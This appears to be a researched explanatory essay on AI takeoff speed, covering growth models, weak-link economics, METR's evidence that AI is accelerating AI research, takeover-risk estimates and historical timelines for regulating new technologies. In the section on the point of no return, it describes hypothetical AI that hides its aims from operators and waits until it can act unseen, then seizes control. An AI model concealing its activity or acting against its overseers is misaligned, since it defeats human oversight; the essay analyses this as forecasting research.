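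Erdil and Besiroglu write the combined economy as

output = A × K^β

A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can buy, which now includes workers. β is 1 if doubling K doubles output, and lower if limited land or minerals hold output back. Because research also grows with output, growth accelerates without limit whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1. So even if doubling every machine and worker raised output by only a little over 60%, each doubling of the economy would still come faster than the last.

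A narrower version of this loop runs inside AI companies, where AI helps to build better AI. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the mathematics in August 2026. Most models, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, take the form

rate of improvement = k × A^r

where A now measures how capable or efficient the AI is. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a particular date, as output does in Roodman's equation. A value above 1 is plausible because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so each improvement also enlarges the research staff. Whether r exceeds 1 depends on whether the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

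Ord thinks that growth to infinity by a fixed date is harder to get than these models suggest. Each round of improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to design, train and test the next system, and that time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, improvement could still be much faster than exponential. Ord's curves describe AI, so we can infer little from them about how many houses or hospital beds the economy produces.

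Davidson's 2023 report combined both kinds of feedback in one model. Assuming AGI arrived by 2100, he estimated about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in less than three years, and about an 80% chance that this would take less than ten. He expected actual use to spread more slowly, with about ten years between AI doing 20% of the economy's tasks and doing more than 95% of them, assuming its aims matched those of its makers.

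Those odds are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson thought that the AI of the time could not readily do even 1% of tasks, and that AGI would take enormous computing power. When he cut that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff in under three years rose to about 70%. Newer models mostly drop the scale that runs from 20% to 100% of tasks. A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which Ord discusses, starts with AI that already does research as well as people and calculates how fast its efficiency then improves.

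The 2023 model did allow for bottlenecks, but when the blogger at Astral Codex Ten tried different settings, he found it hard to avoid an explosion. He could avoid one by assuming that research is very hard to split among many workers, or that the tasks AI can't do hold up everything else. Economists have concentrated on the second kind of bottleneck.

### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks the economy is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) asks what would happen if the United States suddenly had infinite software. Software is about 2% of the economy, so Americans would be about 2% richer. Jones's phone has 100 million times as many transistors as he could have carried in the early 1970s, yet computing still accounts for less than 5% of American output.

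The formal version treats output as a combination of many tasks and uses a number, σ, for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5. At that value the formula becomes simple:

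output = 1 / (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + …)

Here s is a task's share of spending at the start, m is the amount of the task the economy now gets as a multiple of the starting amount, and output starts at 1. With infinite software, the software term drops to zero, the other terms add up to 0.98, and output is 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

Now suppose AI takes over another 5% of tasks every year and can do an unlimited amount of them, while people do the remaining tasks exactly as before.

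| Year | Tasks automated | Output | Growth over the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | |
| 4 | 20% | 1.25 | 6% |
| 12 | 60% | 2.5 | 13% |
| 16 | 80% | 5 | 25% |
| 18 | 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 19 | 95% | 20 | 100% |

After ten years, AI does half of all tasks and output has only doubled. From year 12, output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, which is a "slow" takeoff by Christiano's test. Automation proceeds at a steady pace throughout, but the tasks not yet automated are weak links that hold growth down for more than a decade. Growth then explodes as the last of them are automated. If automation stopped at 95%, output would stay at 20 times its original level until people got better at the remaining 5%.

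The example favors the explosive case by making automated tasks free and unlimited, and the cautious case by keeping people from moving into the tasks that remain. The choice of σ matters more than either assumption. Jones says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. Output would rise by about 60% at a σ of 0.2, but to almost seven times its original level at 0.5, which is not modest. According to Korinek and colleagues, published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and above 1 there are no weak links.

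Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ below 0.5 and fitted a model of this kind to American history. In their model, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

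They then ran the model forward and found that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that this leaves output just 4% higher by 2040. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth on that path reaches 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

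Even on the fast path, AI spreads automation through the economy only as quickly as computing companies automated themselves in the past. The path doesn't cover the case the takeoff debate is about, in which AI learns to do nearly every task within a few years.

### Growth of 4 or 5 per cent

In September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argued against the double-digit growth forecasts common in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks annual growth could be 30% or more in the coming decade.

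Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, do not doubt the technology. They think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and will continue. They still call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, though they decline to call it a forecast. They also concede that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking numbers produces an explosion. Their objection is that the explosion needs five things to be true together:

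- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes, and don't shift their money to personal services, scarce materials or other things it can't fully produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

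A list like this is a strong argument if its items are independent, since five conditions that each have a 70% chance would all hold only about one time in six. But these conditions tend to hold together. AI good enough to automate most of the economy would probably automate a lot of research too, so granting the first condition makes the last much more likely. The last may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30% with no technological progress. The condition about spending repeats the weak-link argument, and it seems the strongest of the five.

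Moll and Imas recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Being twice as rich in 15 years would seem like a lot to most people, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Being ten times as rich in the same period requires 16.6%. This is a useful check on casual claims about growth rates. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because our sense of what is a lot comes from living in an economy that grows by about 2% a year.

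They have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their argument, which covers 10 to 15 years and uses a threshold of 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for things made by people. They thought none was decisive. They complained that critics rarely estimate how much a bottleneck would limit growth. A critic might say that energy is scarce, for example, but not whether the scarcity would hold growth to 5% or to 50%. They took regulation more seriously, though it would probably have to be lasting and worldwide to stop explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a country that waived building permits could soon have most of the world's industry.

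### From 0.07 points to 15 per cent

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers he multiplied in 2024: AI affects 20% of the economy's tasks, it is profitable to use in 23% of those, it cuts costs there by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

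Productivity therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers (60%, 50%, 40% and 57%) into the same formula and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. The gap is this large because each of their inputs is somewhat higher and the differences multiply.

Both calculations take AI's abilities as roughly fixed. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), low estimates are based only on recent models such as GPT-4 (2023), while high ones assume AGI. Acemoglu's figure therefore estimates how much the AI of about 2024 could raise productivity, and AI has improved greatly since then.

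Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, built three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 and attached no probabilities to them. Output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy grows by 15% a year. At that rate output doubles in about five years, though Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives 4.5. Both are slightly slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

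Moll and Imas cite these scenarios as support because only the extreme one reaches double-digit growth. The support is thin because the scenarios stop in 2030 and contain no advances in robotics. Automated research adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three. The economists who built the model say that it leaves out important feedback, cannot produce an explosion driven by research, and probably understates the effect of automated research. More than one outside reviewer made the same criticism, while others thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment. The model does show that growth could reach 15% without robots or a research explosion if AI were very capable and firms adopted it very fast.

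### Growth so far

None of this is visible yet in world output. On 4 December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projected world economic growth of 3.2% that year and 3.3% in each of the next two (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). It thought AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. If the whole world gained the full 0.6 points, output would double in about 18 years instead of 21.

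In the United States, where much of the money is going, the effect is also small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that building data centres had raised output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Most of the equipment is imported, so making it adds to output abroad rather than in America.

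Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, sees only small and debatable signs that AI has made American workers more productive. His 0.6% is extra spending, while takeoff models depend on extra capacity to produce, so a construction boom is no evidence that the feedback loop has started. Weak productivity growth isn't good evidence that the loop won't start either, since total growth in the factory example above rises only from 3% to 6% in the first ten years.

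If the whole world grew at the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas suggest for advanced economies, output would double in 14 to 18 years. That would at best match the postwar boom and be about a quarter as fast as a "slow" takeoff.

### Which AI, and by when

Many of these figures are estimates of different things. Some are about what happens once AI can replace human labour, whenever that is. Others are about a particular decade, and depend on a guess about how good AI will be by then and how widely people will use it.

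| Source | Assumption about AI | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in MIT Stone Center | About as able as in 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 points added to productivity growth |
| Moll and Imas | Great advances, incomplete automation | Next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Does almost half of cognitive work, no new robots | 2030 | 15% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path | Automates everything at the computer industry's pace | 2040 | 13% |
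| Erdil and Besiroglu | Can replace workers in general | Once it exists | Above 30% |

Only the last row describes AI that fully replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu also forecast about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth would happen by 2100. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report these as the odds of explosive growth *if* AI that can broadly replace labour is developed. But the original odds cover both the automation and the growth, so the odds of explosive growth given such AI must be higher than even.

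*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the best attempt to separate the question of how capable AI will become from that of how much growth would follow. From October 2025 to February 2026, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Respondents also forecast growth in a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks, runs businesses as well as a very good chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. That estimate is already dated, given the pace of AI in 2026, but the forecast for growth within the scenario doesn't depend on it.

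That forecast was 3.5% a year. The economists were much less sure of it than of their main forecast, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050. The top of that range is still far below 19%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive. O'Neill and colleagues therefore explain only part of the gap when they say that optimists assume AGI and economists don't.

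The scenario described what AI could do in 2030, and the instructions warned respondents that laws, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations might delay its use. So an economist who answered 3.5% may have believed that weak links would remain even with AI this good, or that firms and governments would take decades to adopt it. Only the first belief contradicts the takeoff models, since the second just delays the growth.

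## Can AI advance quickly while the economy barely changes?

If firms take decades to adopt AI, faster growth will come late, but the dangers may come sooner. An AI system that could seize power, or help a small group seize it, would not need to be widely adopted first. Christiano's test may therefore measure the wrong thing, because output could start to grow faster only after the events that worry people have happened.

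### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day might come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training ends, or years earlier, when a less advanced system pushes events off course. He thought it more likely that people would lose this ability gradually.

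Growth speeds up when AI acquires certain abilities and firms have had time to use them. The point of no return depends on other abilities and has its own delay. Kokotajlo saw no reason why the two sets of abilities, or the two delays, should match, so anyone who expects both events at about the same time has to explain why. He thought the point of no return was reasonably likely to come first, though not certain to.

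In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, firms need several years to spread a new technology widely enough to affect world output. A hostile AGI that hides its aims can take control much sooner, because it only has to neutralise its opposition. People lose control while the inventions that would have raised growth are still spreading. Kokotajlo counts this takeoff as slow because people would have watched AI improve for years by then, even though they would have seen no warning in world output.

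Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By his account, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, and it was fairly clear whose institutions would shape the world. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against leaning heavily on such analogies. This one does show that power can shift a long way before growth does, though the conquests took about two centuries and were obvious to the conquered without any output statistics.

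Kokotajlo later discussed the essay with Christiano, who still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one existed. They disagree about whether useful AI can spread through the economy before much better AI arrives.

Yudkowsky went further than Kokotajlo and expected economic output to stay on trend until the world ended. One reason was that institutions set the pace of the economy. He wrote in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. His other reason was that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its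 operators would wait, because it would expect them to catch it, whereas one that could hide everything would act. Its ability would have improved smoothly, but its operators would see nothing until it acted.

Christiano's essay argues that because people build AI to be useful, its usefulness should improve steadily, and its economic effects should build up along with it. This is a good argument about systems that companies sell, but it is weaker for systems that a company keeps for its own research, because the work those systems do adds little to economic output until somebody sells the result.

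### Human output plus AI output

Output can also lag in a world without hostile AI. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, which showed how a small but fast-growing AI sector can take over the economy almost without warning, prompted Christiano to work through a simple version in the comments. Suppose AI can do whatever people can do, so that

total output = human output + AI output

The table keeps human output at 100 and lets AI output triple every year.

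| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output doubles in the fifth year. Over the previous four years it grows by a factor of 1.98, about 1% short of the doubling that Christiano's definition of "slow" requires. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over those four years, and the takeoff counts as slow. Growth in human output of 0.4% a year would be enough.

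The speed of AI's growth therefore decides the result. If AI output multiplies by g every year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling begins when

AI output = human output / (g − 2)

If AI output only doubles each year (g = 2), total output never doubles within a year, because its growth rate approaches 100% without reaching it. For larger values of g, the one-year doubling begins sooner, when AI is a smaller share of output, and the economy grows less beforehand.

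| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | Total output over the previous four years | The same, if human output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never begins | | |
| 3 | 100% | × 1.98 | × 2.19 |
| 4 | 50% | × 1.50 | × 1.67 |
| 10 | 12.5% | × 1.12 | × 1.26 |

If human output grows 3% a year, the takeoff is "fast" when AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year, even if AI improves smoothly.

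Christiano accepted that this made a fast takeoff more likely by his own test. He had given it a 30% chance when he wrote the essay, and he now gave it 40% to 50%. But nearly all of that probability was on scenarios close to the dividing line. He gave less than 10% to abrupt scenarios, in which AI more or less skips the intermediate stages, and that estimate had kept falling. He had become more confident that AI would improve continuously, but less so that the improvement would show up in the economy in time.

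He also thought that AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year. He still leaned slightly towards a slow takeoff because the model leaves out complementarity, the extra output that people and AI produce by working together than they would separately. For example, an AI that can write a program but can't work out what the customer wants is more useful with a person who can. Including complementarity makes output rise earlier.

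A modest amount of complementarity makes a large difference. Hanson's formula for combining two growth modes can also combine people and AI. With a set at one half, which still makes AI a fairly good substitute for people, it becomes

total output = (√human output + √AI output)²

If AI output quadruples every year and human output stays constant, total output now grows about 2.7 times in the four years before the first one-year doubling, instead of 1.5 times. The takeoff therefore easily counts as slow. It would not if AI output grew more than fivefold a year.

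If AI can handle only short tasks, people have to plan the work and join the pieces together. Christiano gave about a 30% chance that this kind of complementarity alone would make the takeoff unambiguously slow.

He added that the answer could depend on how statisticians measure growth. AI that improves AI may earn little now but be worth a great deal later, so growth would appear earlier if they counted the value of the research when it happened instead of counting only sales. He thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it transformed the world. He expected a slow takeoff if it earned tens of trillions of dollars. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how much investors paid for a stake in AI's future. He could easily imagine AI earning trillions, since the growth he saw would reach that level in five to ten more years, and he thought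 a transformation was more likely in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

### AI progress in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures progress without relying on sales. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The world economy grows by less than 1% in 3.6 months.

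The trend matters for the complementarity that Christiano hoped would slow things down. If it continued, models would be able, before the end of 2028, to do tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours. It also matters for his disagreement with Kokotajlo, because by the time a firm had spent a year fitting a model into its work, newer models would be able to handle tasks ten times as long.

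But a tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as valuable, and the 27 hours refer to tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result immediately, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks requiring judgment on which models did poorly. In one, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes the same kind of judgment, and the best choice may not be clear for months.

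The more striking evidence came two weeks earlier, from METR staff who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

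The published evidence for the doubling is a single index that combines benchmark results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the speed-up an illusion, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other developers go faster.

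### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, or one unit a year. For total progress to double from two units a year to four while computing power grows as before, algorithms have to supply three units, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the progress to begin with, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times as fast.

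Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If research time and experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of research time, so Anthropic would need four to nine times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Anthropic would need still more labour to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates about ten times as much, which she compares to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Both estimates are uncertain, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the two are close.

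This would hardly affect the economy outside Anthropic. A few thousand people could get ten times as much done while world output grew at its usual rate, because their work is to make the next model. Cotra thought the company had already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

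Kokotajlo is now a member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group quickly revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the most aggressive version of their model had predicted a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

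The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep AI and lose all its human researchers than give up AI and keep a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

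The group published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The larger weakness is that most of these methods rely on the same few facts about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9, much of the revision disappears.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano has also moved his dates earlier. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (16 November 2026). He said AI had gone from a hypothetical future danger to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months", and confirmed that he meant the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity. He put that risk nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions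 that would slow them down a lot.

Christiano thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry was that AI is automating AI development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. None of this requires the wider economy to adopt AI.

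Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on that work: "I think they should stop that right now." He argues that better security now would make a later slowdown possible. A company that saw its superintelligence going wrong would want to stop, but stopping would achieve little if China could steal the system or the recipe for it. He also doubted that the companies' ways of assessing risk were good enough for them to notice trouble in time.

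The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described almost the same world in 2016. Christiano can still expect continuous progress, since nothing in the interview requires a sudden jump in ability. But he had expected AI's earnings to climb for years before the transformation, and there would be little time for that if superintelligence arrived by late 2027, which he gives a one-in-three chance.

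### Could the acceleration fade?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that the process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He cited sharply diminishing returns, ideas that get harder to find, and the exponentially growing resources that companies need merely to keep up the pace. He saw no sign of acceleration, but he admitted that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

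A rough calculation helps to explain what "sustain itself" means. Suppose each improvement in AI produces enough extra research for a further improvement f times as large. The improvements add up to

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

as long as f is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Naam's estimate puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would raise total progress by 11% to 25%. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 would put f at about 0.4. On this crude reckoning, METR's November findings contradict Naam's estimate and his remark about acceleration, but the loop is still well short of running away.

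But the calculation treats f as fixed, while AI has been taking over more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against Naam, but the removed evidence makes it hard to say how much. AI's weakness in judgment is a more concrete reason for doubt. Researchers who get code written ten times as fast still have to decide which experiments are worth running, and if AI can't do that well, human judgment will limit how fast the research goes.

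Ege Erdil, whose work with Besiroglu made the case for growth above 30%, is also less sure than the AI Futures Project that the change is near. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

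Even Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. None of these people thinks that ordinary growth in world output shows that AI isn't advancing.

### When the label comes too late

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who discuss timelines often have different events in mind. He lists six, including AI taking over AI research, AI's effects on the physical world, and the point of no return. Christiano's test covers only the physical effects that show up in economic output. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks a point of no return that year is possible but unlikely.

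Suppose the superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027. World output grew by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028, about twice the American growth rate in 1942. If AI then spread quickly enough to double output in 2029, the takeoff would almost certainly count as "fast", even if each model had been only a little better than the last.

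Now suppose that regulation and old habits hold the economy back, and output doubles between 2029 and 2033, then again in 2034. This takeoff counts as "slow", although superintelligence would have existed for years before the four-year doubling was complete, and people might have lost control of it in 2028. The label depends on how quickly firms adopted AI, and would be the same whether or not anybody had time to respond to the danger.

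Someone who waited for unusual growth figures before acting would have little time even in the mildest of these cases. In the example where AI output triples every year, the first growth figure higher than those of the postwar boom is 7%. Two years later, AI produces as much as all the people in the world.

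## How long do governments take to control a new technology?

Governments can write rules based on what AI systems do, before economic growth becomes unusual. Whether they would finish in time depends on how long such rules take, and the dates of past cases help in judging this.

The time can be divided into four stages, in which governments notice a danger and accept that it needs a response, agree on the response, make it binding, and enforce it. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgment, because officials often work on a problem for years before anyone records a starting date.

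### Nuclear weapons

Governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons at once. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to seek international control. In March 1946, a panel of American advisers proposed an international authority that would own the plants and materials needed to make a bomb. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations, with the major change that violators would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

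Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before anyone discussed controls, and was already rushing to build its own. The United States would not give up its weapons until adequate controls existed. The plan had failed by early 1947, about eighteen months after Hiroshima.

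Later efforts were less ambitious. President Eisenhower proposed an agency for peaceful atomic energy in December 1953, and 81 countries approved its statute in October 1956. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in July 1957, according to the IAEA's *History*. Its job was to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to make sure that nobody used its help for military purposes.

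A treaty to keep more countries from getting the bomb took another eleven years. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* traces it to a resolution that Ireland proposed at the UN in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union offered separate drafts in 1965 and identical ones in 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb, and entered into force in March 1970 with 46 members. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs, and Israel had secretly acquired the means to build one.

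Enforcement took even longer. IAEA inspections missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the agency adopted a stronger inspection agreement, 27 years after the treaty entered into force, and each country may choose whether to accept it.

Controls on nuclear weapons were worth having even though they took decades to negotiate. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although nearly 30 could build them. Negotiators could take that long because a bomb needs scarce material and enormous plants, which kept the number of nuclear powers small in the meantime. AI is also expensive to develop, but a trained model can be copied for almost nothing.

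### Ozone and climate

The ozone treaty is the one people usually cite as a success. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, had been on the market for decades when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they were harming the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet rays. Scientists debated the idea for years and industry challenged it. As the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Vienna Convention at 40* recalls, estimates of the likely damage swung widely from year to year, and some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole theory. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.)

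In March 1985, eleven years after the warning, governments adopted a convention in Vienna that promised "appropriate measures" but restricted no chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Talks on limits could follow quickly because the Vienna convention had already given UNEP the power to start them, as EARTH Magazine's *September 16, 1987* explains. Forty-six countries signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, 28 months after the report.

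The Montreal Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, but the last members did not give up CFCs until 2010, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. That was 36 years after the 1974 warning.

Governments have moved more slowly on climate change. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, and in 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for them. A negotiating committee first met in 1991, and a framework convention opened for signature in 1992, according to the United Nations' *Climate negotiations timeline* (2018). That was quick for a treaty, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for developed countries, but took eight years to enter into force.

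The Paris Agreement followed in December 2015, 27 years after the IPCC's founding. It covered nearly every country and took effect within a year, partly because each country chooses its own target and none of the targets is binding. This also allowed President Obama to join without Senate approval, according to *History of UN Climate Talks* by C2ES, an American climate policy group.

Governments can evidently agree quickly on a text that requires little of them, but rules that put a company or a country at a disadvantage in a race to build AI would require a large sacrifice.

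### Federal rules in the United States

Treaties are slow partly because many governments have to agree, so a single national agency ought to be quicker. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 American rules on subjects such as car safety, drinking water and drug labels. The rules took just over four years on average from the point when an agency took them up to the final text, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. Rules from the financial regulator averaged just over one year, and those from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged seven.

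GAO warned that its sample did not represent all rules, and the agencies were often unsure when work on a rule had started. The publication dates of proposed and final rules are more reliable. Agencies took from about half a year to nearly five years to get from the proposed rule to the final one, and for most rules, they had spent at least as long writing the proposal.

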